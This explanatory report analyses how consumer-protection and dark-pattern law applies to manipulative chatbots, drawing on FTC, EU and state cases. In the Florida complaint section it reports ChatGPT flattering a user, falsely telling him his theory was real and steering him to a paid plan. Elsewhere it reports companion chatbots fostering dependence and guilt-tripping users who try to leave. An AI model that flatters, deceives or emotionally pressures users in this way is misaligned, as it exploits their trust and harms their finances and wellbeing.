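The past cases closest to a manipulative chatbot involved invented admirers, call-centre staff whom customers had to get past to cancel, and, in some cases, paid advice that posed as impartial. They come closer than the cases about confusing buttons and hidden subscriptions because the companies influenced people through words. Even so, regulators relied on something fairly concrete, such as a false impression, a charge the customer had not agreed to or an obstacle to leaving, and none of the cases below was based on guilt, flattery or affection alone.

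The largest penalties come from cases about screens, and these show what a regulator can prove when everybody sees roughly the same thing.

### The Fortnite button

Epic Games makes the video game Fortnite, in which players spend real money on items such as costumes. According to the FTC, the game's buttons were so confusing and inconsistent that players could be charged for pressing a single button, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Children could buy items without a parent's consent, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

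The FTC brought the case under Section 5, as the law firm Willkie notes. It also alleged that Epic had ignored more than a million complaints and repeated warnings from its employees. Epic agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds, and the FTC made the order final the following March. Epic had consented to the order, so there was no appeal. The order bars Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking out customers for disputing a charge. The proposed order also required cancelling to be as simple as making the charge, according to another law firm, Venable (2022).

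A shopping assistant could commit the same fault without any buttons. If a customer writes "those are nice" about a pair of boots and the assistant orders them, she has paid for something without agreeing to it, just as the Fortnite player did. The comparison is much weaker if the assistant talks her into the boots over twenty minutes and she then types "yes, buy them", because the assistant has changed what she intends, whereas Epic's players did not intend their purchases.

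### Amazon's offers to stay

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 under Section 5 and ROSCA over Prime, the company's subscription for fast delivery and video. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used confusing screens to enroll millions of people without their consent, and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. Staff had nicknamed the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and in internal comments called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

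In September 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated "the plain text of ROSCA" by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all of Prime's terms (quoted in MLex, *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon*, 2025). Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025) reports that he left the rest of the disputed conduct to a jury. Amazon settled in the first week of the trial, before the jury could rule, and agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The company said in a statement to Fortune (2025) and other outlets that it and its executives had "always followed the law."

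The settlement requires Amazon to disclose Prime's terms clearly, get express consent before charging, and let customers cancel through the same medium they used to join. It must also give people a clear button for declining Prime, and that button cannot be labeled "No, I don't want Free Shipping". This American order therefore forbids Amazon from confirmshaming, but only for Prime and only because Amazon agreed to it.

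The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) defines a "Save Offer" as an attempt by Amazon to retain a customer who wants to cancel, including any "reason to retain an agreement". This definition is the most interesting part of the order for chatbots. Customers who inadvertently accepted a Save Offer while trying to cancel may qualify for a refund, as may those who began cancelling online and did not finish.

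Much of what the language app's assistant told Meera would fit this definition, including the half-price deal and the question about her grandmother. The order bans a cancellation process that is difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming, but it does not ban save offers. An assistant under the same order could probably mention the grandmother once, as long as it then cancelled the plan promptly.

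### X's blue tick

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, 120 million euros against X (formerly Twitter). Of that, 45 million euros concerned the blue tick beside some users' names. For 13 years the tick had meant that Twitter had confirmed who ran an account, but from November 2022 subscribers could get one for about $8 a month.

According to the European Commission's decision (2025), X kept almost the same badge and told anyone who clicked on it that "This account is verified". Yet the Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users who wanted to know what the tick now meant had to click three times to reach a separate help page.

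The Commission also relied on an American survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that the tick still required proof of identity. It had evidence of what the company knew, too. Before the launch, Twitter employees had written a long document warning about confusion and impersonation, and a former employee confirmed this to the Commission in an interview. X accepted in its risk assessment that some users might mistake the tick for an identity check. It told the Commission that it had not researched how users understood the tick.

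X objected that the survey was small, American and not peer-reviewed, and that the Commission had not tested whether the average European user was likely to be deceived. The Commission replied that consumer testing would be a disproportionate burden in a straightforward case, because calling an account verified when nobody has verified it is obviously deceptive. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observes that outside researchers could in principle have reached most of the same results without confidential information. He thinks the Commission may need further investigative tools for harder cases, such as proving that TikTok's feed is addictive.

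Chatbot cases would probably divide similarly. If a companion character tells users it is a licensed therapist, a regulator can compare that claim with the facts, as the Commission did with the tick. If users become attached to the character over several months and then struggle to stop paying, the case looks much more like the one about TikTok's feed. Outsiders would also find it harder to repeat the Commission's work, because they cannot see private conversations.

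X's other main argument was that users make no decision when they merely look at a badge. The Commission answered that the Digital Services Act protects more than buying decisions, and that a user who judges whether an account is authentic is making a decision. On that reading, a regulator could act against a false claim that damages people's trust but loses them no money, provided the law applies to the chatbot.

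The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would comply and 90 to end the deception, with daily penalties if it failed. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three court challenges from February 2026, brought by X's companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk. In EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the parent company argues, among other things, that the Commission stretched "free and informed decisions" to cover users' general perception of a service. If the EU's General Court accepts this, regulators will have to identify a more specific choice that the deception affected.

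### Admirers who did not exist

JDI Dating, a British company, ran 18 dating websites where people could set up a free profile. The FTC said in 2014 that soon after joining, users received an email saying another member had sent them a "wink". The sender appeared to be an interested single person nearby. To reply, the user had to buy a subscription for $10 to $30 a month.

The messages almost always came from computer-generated profiles that JDI called "Virtual Cupids", with photos and personal details that imitated those of real members. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small letter "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which the FTC thought users were unlikely to see, let alone understand. The FTC alleged that the messages led many people to pay, and that JDI failed to tell subscribers about automatic renewal. JDI agreed to stop using the fake profiles and to pay $616,165. It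 did not admit wrongdoing, according to ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*.

Two years later the FTC and a group of states similarly alleged that the operators of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, had used fake profiles of women to turn men into paying members. The operators settled the case, which also covered a very large data breach, for $1.6 million.

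More recent cases concern teenagers. NGL Labs ran an app for receiving anonymous messages from friends. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company itself had sent users messages such as "are you straight?", and then offered to reveal the senders for up to $9.99 a week. Subscribers got only vague hints. When customers complained, an executive reacted with "lol suckers". NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering such apps to people under 18. In 2025 the FTC sued the company behind Sendit, a rival app, alleging that it too sent provocative fake messages and misled users about what a subscription would reveal.

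These cases are the closest in spirit to a manipulative AI companion. Software, or a company hiding behind it, sent people messages that seemed to show a personal interest in them, because loneliness and curiosity lead people to subscribe. In their farewell experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that hinting at something more to come kept people talking longest. An anonymous message that requires payment to reveal the sender's name appeals to the same impulse.

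However, in each of these cases the FTC alleged that no real person had written the messages. A dating site that let a language model flirt with its members under human names would be doing what JDI did, with more fluent messages. JDI's small icon also suggests that such a site could not rely on an obscure "AI" label to correct the impression the messages created.

The JDI case is much harder to apply to an app that openly presents its character as an AI. Suppose the app sends a lapsed subscriber the message "I wrote something for you last night" and asks for payment before showing it. The appeal is the same as in JDI's emails, but the subscriber knows the sender is an AI. If the app wrote nothing until she paid, the FTC could still challenge that smaller falsehood. If it had already written something, the JDI case would give the FTC little help, even though some users will feel just as strongly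 drawn to reply.

### Advice with a hidden sponsor

Another line of cases is more than a century old. Lesley Fair's article for the National Association of Attorneys General describes a 1917 FTC action against a vacuum cleaner company's newspaper advertisement that looked like a column of advice about household appliances.

Fair also describes a website that ranked lenders and called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased". The FTC alleged that lenders bought their positions. The company's staff encouraged lenders to pay more by showing them statistics on how often consumers clicked on those near the top.

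This is very close to the book-shopping experiment, in which assistants praised sponsored titles and were lukewarm about the rest. The ranking website made the FTC's case easier by claiming to be unbiased, which a shopping assistant need not do. But Fair quotes the agency's 2015 policy, which treats advertisements as deceptive if they mislead people into believing they are independent or impartial. The format can create that belief without an express claim, as the advice column did.

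The old cases may therefore be more useful against chatbots than the famous ones about buttons. The FTC objected to a hidden goal in the advice column, and in the experiments an assistant with a hidden goal changed many choices whether or not it also used guilt or fear. But the FTC would still have to show that users took the assistant's advice as impartial, and the old cases do not obviously help against an assistant that openly says it works for the shop and then pressures the customer.

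### Having to talk to someone in order to leave

Vonage, an internet telephone company, let customers sign up online but made them speak to a live "retention agent" to cancel. In 2022 the FTC brought a case under Section 5 and ROSCA, and Vonage agreed to pay $100 million in refunds and to simplify cancellation. According to the FTC, the company had made the right phone number hard to find, kept short hours on the cancellation line and surprised people with large fees for leaving. Vonage continued to charge some customers after they had cancelled.

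This is the closest case to Meera's, because an assistant that handles cancellations does the retention agent's job. It is a good precedent for her first problem, the missing cancel button on the language app's account page. It is less helpful on the conversation itself, because the FTC mostly described how hard it was to reach an agent and the cost of leaving. A chatbot answers immediately at any hour. A company could make it reachable in one click and defend it as more convenient than a phone line, while giving it far more persuasive material than an employee with a script has.

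The length of the conversation might still matter. According to Fair, a panellist at an FTC workshop used the word "sludge" for processes so tiresome that people give up, and an assistant can create sludge while remaining polite. But ROSCA requires a simple way to stop the charges and doesn't regulate the tone of the conversation. Two counter-offers before the assistant stops the charges might be acceptable, but ten probably would not be. The Vonage settlement doesn't establish how many are too many.

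In one recent case, a chatbot was part of the sign-up process for JustAnswer, which sells answers from experts such as doctors and lawyers. According to Michigan Public's (2026) summary of the investigators' account, people who clicked on an advertisement were taken to an assistant called Pearl, which asked further questions about their problem and then sent them a form to join for $1 or $5. Once they had entered their card details, JustAnswer charged them both that fee and a much higher monthly subscription.

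The FTC filed its complaint in January 2026 under ROSCA and the FTC Act, seeking refunds and civil penalties from the company and its chief executive. It alleges that customers never affirmatively agreed to the subscription. Pearl was involved, but the alleged violation took place on the payment form and would be much the same if a plain questionnaire had taken Pearl's place.

The FTC could try a stronger argument in such a case. Somebody who has just spent five minutes describing a lump in her breast to an apparently attentive assistant may be in no state to look for a monthly price in small print. The FTC judges deception by the whole course of dealing, so Pearl's questions could help to explain why a reasonable person missed the terms. The conversation would then be part of the evidence, and the agency would not have to prove that it was illegal in itself. But a company could easily answer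 this argument by making the price impossible to miss. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that JustAnswer now displays its pricing prominently.

### What decided the cases

A chatbot case could share several features with earlier cases, depending on what the chatbot said and what the company built around it.

| Feature | Earlier cases | A chatbot case would share it if | It would lack it if |
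|---|---|---|---|
| False impression | X, JDI, NGL, the lender rankings | The chatbot poses as a person, invents a deadline or hides a sponsor | It relies on affection, guilt or true facts |
| Charge without consent | Epic, Amazon, JustAnswer | It treats a vague reply as a yes | The user knowingly agrees to pay |
| Obstructed exit | Amazon, Vonage | The user can cancel only by talking to it | A cancel button also works |
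| Evidence of knowledge | Epic, Amazon, X, NGL | Instructions, test results or complaints reveal the pressure | The behaviour emerged in training and nobody looked for it |
| One design for many users | Epic, Amazon, X | Every user's chatbot has the same system prompt | The pressure depends on each user's history |

Unwanted charges are probably the easiest of these harms to explain to a judge, and they dominate recent American enforcement. AARP mentions a $150 million settlement with Adobe in 2026 over hidden termination fees, a pending suit against Uber over its subscription programme, and a $7.5 million settlement with the meal-kit company HelloFresh in California. Each customer's loss in such cases appears on a bank statement, but a lonely user who loses her evenings to a free companion chatbot has no such record, so an enforcer would have to describe her injury another way.

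A practice can be deceptive under American law even if nobody intended to deceive, so the FTC did not need the internal documents in which Amazon's employees called the practice a cancer to prove deception. But such documents can help show what a company knew, which affects whether it can be fined. The FTC Act allows civil penalties for breaking a rule only if the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful. Fines under the Digital Services Act likewise require intention or negligence, and the Commission used internal warnings at Twitter to help show that X had at least been negligent.

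Chatbot companies may leave less evidence of this kind. Fair notes that some companies have tested several versions of an advertisement and kept whichever got the best response, even when it introduced a misleading claim. Someone at such a company at least wrote that claim and could read it. When developers train a model on how long people keep talking, nobody has to write the manipulative sentence, and the records may show only that conversations got longer. But a company that stores its users' conversations has a far more complete record of what it told them than Vonage could have had of its phone calls, unless Vonage taped them all.

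### How much a settlement is worth

Most of the American cases here ended in settlements, which limits what they prove. In a typical settlement, a company agrees to pay and change its conduct without admitting that it broke the law. Amazon, for example, neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations and gave up its right to appeal. A judge approves the settlement but does not decide the disputed facts.

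The order then binds the company and the people acting with it. If another shop copies the "No, I don't want Free Shipping" button, the FTC cannot punish that shop for violating Amazon's order. The FTC has to bring a new case and prove that the button breaks a law.

Settlements are also weaker than contested orders under the FTC Act. If the FTC wins a contested administrative case and issues a final order against one company, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. Consent orders don't give it this power. The order against Epic was a consent order, so the FTC couldn't use it to seek civil penalties from a chatbot company, however similar the conduct.

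Settlements have practical influence. Lawyers read them to predict what the FTC will target next, and a company that sees a rival pay $2.5 billion may redesign its own cancellation process without waiting for a ruling. But settlements also reflect the cost and risk of a trial. A company may pay to end a weak case against it, and the agency may accept terms that no court would have ordered. The ban on Amazon's confirmshaming button could be one of those terms, because Judge Chun never decided whether the wording was illegal.

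His ruling on billing information carries more weight, since he reached it over Amazon's objections. But it is a single trial judge's decision, which other judges may find convincing but do not have to follow, and it concerns the order in which a website shows its terms and asks for a card number. Applied to a subscription sold in conversation, it would require the assistant to state the terms before asking for payment details, but it would not limit what else the assistant may say to make the sale.

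In the Commission's decision against X, unlike in a settlement, a regulator found a violation and published detailed reasons. The decision binds only the companies and the man it names, but the Commission can apply the same reasoning to another platform. Until the General Court rules, though, a company facing such a case can argue that the reasoning is wrong. A judgment in the Commission's favour would carry much more weight than the fine does now.

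India's cases offer less guidance. The nine penalties that Prokerala reported average roughly 220,000 rupees, or less than $3,000. They show that an authority is prepared to act on named patterns, including confirmshaming, which usually depends on wording. But a large company has little financial reason to contest such a small penalty, so Indian courts may have few chances to decide whether the definitions cover a sentence that a model generated for one customer.

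## What legal action has been taken against AI chatbots for manipulating users?

Regulators, US states and bereaved families have taken action against chatbot companies, but none of the actions described here has led to a finding that a chatbot unlawfully manipulated anyone. Florida has come closest to testing the issue, alleging in a 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to manipulate people into longer conversations and that this pushed users towards paid plans. Italy fined the maker of the AI companion Replika 5 million euros, but for breaching privacy law. Most of the other cases concern danger to children, misleading claims about safety, or product defects.

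### The FTC's position since 2023

At the start of May 2023, FTC staff member Atleson published *The Luring Test*, a post that described chatbots as built to persuade. WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023) relayed it to the law firm's clients as a warning. Atleson began with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot plays on a man's emotions to escape from confinement, and then compared manipulative chatbots with designs the FTC had already challenged in cases about financial offers, in-game purchases and attempts to cancel. He added that a practice can be unlawful even if it doesn't harm every customer, which matters when each customer has a different conversation. Companies, he wrote, should plan for foreseeable uses of their tools and monitor what the tools do after release.

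The agency has had new leadership since then, and the evidence that it still holds this view is mixed. In June 2025 the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) still listed consumer manipulation, especially through highly personalised content, among the FTC's main concerns about AI. This is the firm's interpretation of the agency's signals and doesn't commit the FTC to anything.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed in 2026 is better evidence. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) traces it to an executive order of December 2025, which called for a statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The FTC says companies probably deceive consumers if they steer a system's outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC argues that companies have marketed their products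 as giving the best answer available, so secretly steering the model away from that answer makes the claim misleading. Steptoe, another law firm, reports that the FTC also cites a developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time.

This theory covers part of what Atleson described. If a shop's AI assistant secretly favours books that publishers have paid to promote, it is pursuing an objective that shoppers don't expect. The theory might also apply to a company that trains its model to agree with people to keep them talking, since users expect the model to aim for accuracy. But it is little help to a user whose AI companion begs him not to log off, because the companion has not given him a wrong answer. Steptoe also notes that the FTC treats accuracy as the default expectation "absent contrary disclosure", so a company might avoid the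 problem by telling users about the model's other objectives.

The FTC therefore still objects to chatbots secretly steering users, perhaps more formally than it did in 2023. There is much less evidence that it would now bring a case over a chatbot's use of guilt or affection alone.

### The FTC's inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children and how they make money from users' engagement. The second question is more relevant to manipulation. The FTC issued the orders under its authority to conduct studies, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, mentioned the orders in June 2026 but reported no findings from them.

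CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena requires a company to hand over information but does not accuse it of breaking the law. These subjects suggest that the FTC is mainly interested in safety, although documents about safeguards could also show what a company knew about sycophancy.

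The FTC has also received a complaint that deals more directly with manipulation. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked it to investigate Replika. They alleged that the company advertised deceptively to vulnerable people and designed its companions to encourage emotional dependence. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it or reply publicly, so the complaint is mainly useful so far for showing what a case might look like.

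### Italy's fine on Replika

Replika lets users create a companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. According to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025), its American developer, Luka, marketed the app as a way to improve people's emotional wellbeing. The Italian privacy authority ordered Replika to suspend the service in Italy in February 2023, citing risks to children, and fined Luka in April 2025.

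The facts might have supported a case about emotional pressure, but the authority enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and decided the case on that basis. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarises the decision in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. The authority found three main faults, all of which existed until the day it blocked the app:

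- Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no age checks, although it said that minors could not use the service.

The authority also found weaknesses in the age checks that Luka later introduced, and ordered the company to comply with the law. The authority reserved the right to examine separately whether Luka had a legal basis for using personal data throughout the life of the AI system, including its development. Luka did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters.

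These are findings, so the decision is more authoritative than any of the allegations below. But the authority could have reached all these findings without reading any conversations. An app with a proper privacy policy and reliable age checks could send adults the same messages and commit none of these violations.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) describes it as the first such suit by a state. Four of the suit's ten counts are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, two are for negligence, two are for product liability, and one each is for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

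The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) explicitly accuses OpenAI of manipulation. The state alleges that sycophancy was a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", and that ChatGPT also manipulates people by pretending to have human feelings. It says both behaviors give OpenAI more training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The state does not use the term "dark pattern" in its factual allegations or consumer-law counts.

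Its best example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" and was close to decrypting the nature of the universe. It said he would need the paid version to develop his theory fully, and he upgraded immediately. Whenever he asked whether the theory was real or role-playing, it assured him it was real. After several weeks he learned that the theory was nonsense. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the chat logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

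If the state can prove this account, the Brooks conversation has most of the elements of an ordinary deception case. ChatGPT made false statements about his theory, and they led to a purchase. OpenAI could reply that a reasonable consumer would not believe he had discovered the secret of time travel. But Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and the chatbot kept telling him it was.

Florida uses Brooks's upgrade to illustrate the harm of sycophancy, but none of its counts depends on the sale. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people and of making deceptive representations about ChatGPT's safety, its abilities, the adequacy of its testing and its apparently human characteristics. Its list of deceptive representations does not include Brooks's purchase, and it does not allege that OpenAI instructed the model to promote paid plans in such conversations.

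Of the legal claims in Florida's complaint, the one about human characteristics comes closest to alleging conversational manipulation. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language misrepresent what it is, and that OpenAI uses them to gain users' trust. The claim is very broad, because almost every chatbot calls itself "I". It would also be hard to show that the word makes a reasonable adult think a person is typing, since almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot. Florida partly answers this by arguing that people who know they are talking to a machine may still believe it is aware, and that children may not fully understand the difference.

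### How Florida's law helps the state

Florida's courts define an unfair practice more loosely than the FTC does, as one that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". A judge could apply words like "oppressive" to a chatbot that makes users feel guilty or exploits their loneliness, without first finding a financial loss. The state also pleads the stricter three-part test that the FTC uses.

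In its complaint, Florida also argues that conversations with free users count as trade, because OpenAI provides ChatGPT in exchange for money or "valuable consumer data". If a court agrees, the state could challenge tactics that only keep people talking, though it would still have to prove the injury. India's definitions of confirmshaming and nagging do not clearly cover such tactics.

Another count is for unconscionable conduct, the allegation that OpenAI gave users no meaningful choice and unreasonably bad terms. It rests on take-it-or-leave-it terms of use and on OpenAI's claims about safety, so it would apply equally if the chatbot were always curt with users. The fourth consumer-law count concerns collecting data from children under 13.

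Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including cases where a company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. An April 2025 post by OpenAI may be relevant, because in it the company admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become too supportive and were "disingenuous". Florida treats the sycophancy as deliberate, but the admission is equally consistent with a training mistake. A mistake would be a poor defence for anything that happened after OpenAI had noticed it.

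Some of the state's other evidence is weaker. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That could reflect sycophancy, or people may mostly ask questions whose correct answer is yes. The state also cites a Florida Atlantic University study in which 23% of the teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. This suggests that some users notice pressure, but the study covers chatbots generally and does not show what any company's product said to them.

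Much of Florida's complaint is about suicides, murders and a mass shooting at Florida State University, rather than commercial manipulation. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the people involved, and in one passage it says that ChatGPT "manipulated" a man into suicide. This is a different sense of the word, because OpenAI gained nothing from his death, whereas it gained a subscription from Brooks. The deaths give the state a clearly serious injury, but they also make the case mainly about safety.

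The allegations against OpenAI have not gone to trial. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Neither request would directly stop ChatGPT from using flattery to sell subscriptions to adults. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* reports that OpenAI said it supports practical AI policies and additional safeguards and is continuing its work on safety. When the Florida Attorney General announced the civil case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, a separate criminal investigation into the university shooting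 was also under way.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand better safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

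The states' case begins with the claim that OpenAI manipulated users. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. The states also accuse OpenAI of simulating human compassion to keep people using the chatbot longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the product of "pretending to be their fake friend".

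The states allege more conventional violations of their consumer-protection laws. They say that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's case focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, particularly for minors. On these accounts, the false friendship explains why people believed dangerous advice, but the states do not need to prove that friendliness is illegal. They can compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what it knew, much as the European Commission compared X's blue tick with the checks behind it.

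The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Such an order could limit sycophancy even if the judge never ruled it unlawful, just as Amazon's settlement banned a confirmshaming button that no court had ruled against. Some of the states also want restrictions on AI models that improve themselves, a demand that goes well beyond what most people think of as consumer protection.

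OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. These measures address the charge of neglecting children better than the charge of designing a chatbot that poses as a friend, although break reminders do discourage endless conversation.

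The eight states suing OpenAI may be hoping to repeat their success against social media companies. Their suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The group is still fairly small compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023.

### Character.AI and the families' lawsuits

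In the best-known private case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a companion chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and the complaint quoted its affectionate and sexual messages to him. Garcia claimed that the app was defectively designed, that the company was negligent and failed to warn users, and that it broke the same Florida consumer law that the state is now using against OpenAI.

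The companies denied liability and asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction encourages families to focus on missing age checks and other features of the software, because claims about the chatbot's affectionate words are less certain to succeed.

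Conway ruled only that the claims could proceed, and there was no trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbots' messages were unlawful.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, mainly over harm to children and partly under its consumer-protection law. The company says it has improved its protections for young users, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That reduced the danger to teenagers, but lonely adults can still have these conversations.

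OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. It has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims in three of them, which concern the Florida State shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it is not a product. If courts accept the second argument, families will lose the product-liability claims on which many of these cases rely. State lawsuits would be less affected, because consumer-protection laws usually cover services too. Florida's statute, for example, applies to "any good or service".

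### What the cases depend on

For each dispute, the table lists the conduct separately from the main legal ground. It leaves out the FTC's study and subpoenas, in which the agency has only asked for information.

| Action | Main legal grounds | Role of manipulative dialogue | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Replika's maker | Privacy law, including age checks | None | Fine and order to comply, April 2025 |
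| Advocacy groups' complaint about Replika | Deceptive and unfair practices | Emotional dependence alleged, along with false advertising | Sent to the FTC, January 2025 |
| Florida against OpenAI | Consumer law, negligence, product defects, misrepresentation, nuisance | Manipulation alleged expressly, among many other claims | Injunction sought, September 2026 |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Consumer law, mainly safety claims and missing warnings | Explains why users trusted the chatbot | Filed October 2026 |
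| Kentucky against Character.AI | Consumer law, mainly harm to children | Part of the alleged danger to children | Filed January 2026 |
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI | Product defects, negligence, consumer law | Evidence of the harm | Settlements agreed, January 2026 |

None of these actions is based on manipulative words alone. Florida's suit and the advocacy groups' complaint come closest, but both also allege false advertising, a more familiar charge. Nine of the ten state suits in the table are against OpenAI, and they mainly accuse the company of calling a dangerous product safe.

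Lawyers have good reasons to build cases this way. A privacy regulator can prove that an app had no age checks without examining how the app affected anyone's decisions. A safety claim in an advertisement is public, and its wording is the same for everyone who sees it. A death is plainly a substantial injury, but someone who bought a $20 subscription after weeks of flattery may not think of it as an injury.

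The choice of cases also determines what the courts can decide. A judge could rule against OpenAI on every claim about safety and children without deciding whether an assistant may flatter a healthy adult into upgrading, or use his late wife's name to talk him out of cancelling. If Florida made Brooks's upgrade a separate claim, it would be the best opportunity so far to answer part of that question.

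## Do rules written for interfaces cover what a chatbot says?

None of the lawsuits and fines against chatbot companies described above rests on a law written specifically against dark patterns. Most such laws regulate interface design, and their drafters were thinking mainly of screens and buttons. The European wording is probably broad enough to cover sentences a model generates, but this is unsettled.

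Other limits in these laws exclude most manipulative conversations, however "interface" is defined. California's definition matters only for privacy choices, and the EU's current ban applies only to online platforms. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change or reject the proposal.

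### California's privacy definition

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, an interface is a dark pattern if its design, or the way somebody has manipulated it, substantially undermines people's autonomy, decisions or choices. Voters added the definition in 2020 by approving Proposition 24. Its main use in the act is to invalidate consent that a business obtains through a dark pattern. A business needs consent, for instance, to resume selling a customer's data after the customer has opted out.

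The state's privacy regulations apply the same idea to the methods people use to exercise their rights, such as asking a company to delete their data. Businesses must avoid confusing language in these methods. The regulations also treat a company's intent as only one factor, so a company could not avoid the rules by showing that its chatbot became manipulative during training.

Suppose a user tells an AI companion to delete their chat history, and it replies, "You want to forget everything we've been through?" The act covers deletion because it is a privacy right, so the remaining dispute would be whether the reply is part of a "user interface", a term the act does not define. The act's definition of a dark pattern could also help a user whose companion coaxes them into sharing their contacts by saying that friends don't keep secrets. But the definition does not apply if the companion reproaches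 the user for cancelling a subscription or going to bed, because those are not privacy choices.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers a wider subject. It bars providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their online interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act defines an online interface as "any software, including a website or a part thereof", and includes mobile apps. According to the preamble, a dark pattern can distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

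The article binds far fewer companies than this language suggests, because it applies only to online platforms. An online platform is a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. A shop that sells its own jackets is not a platform, and neither is a chatbot whose replies go only to the person who asked. Small companies, which may include some makers of AI companions, are mostly exempt even if they run platforms. Character.AI is more likely to be covered, because its users publish characters for other people to talk to.

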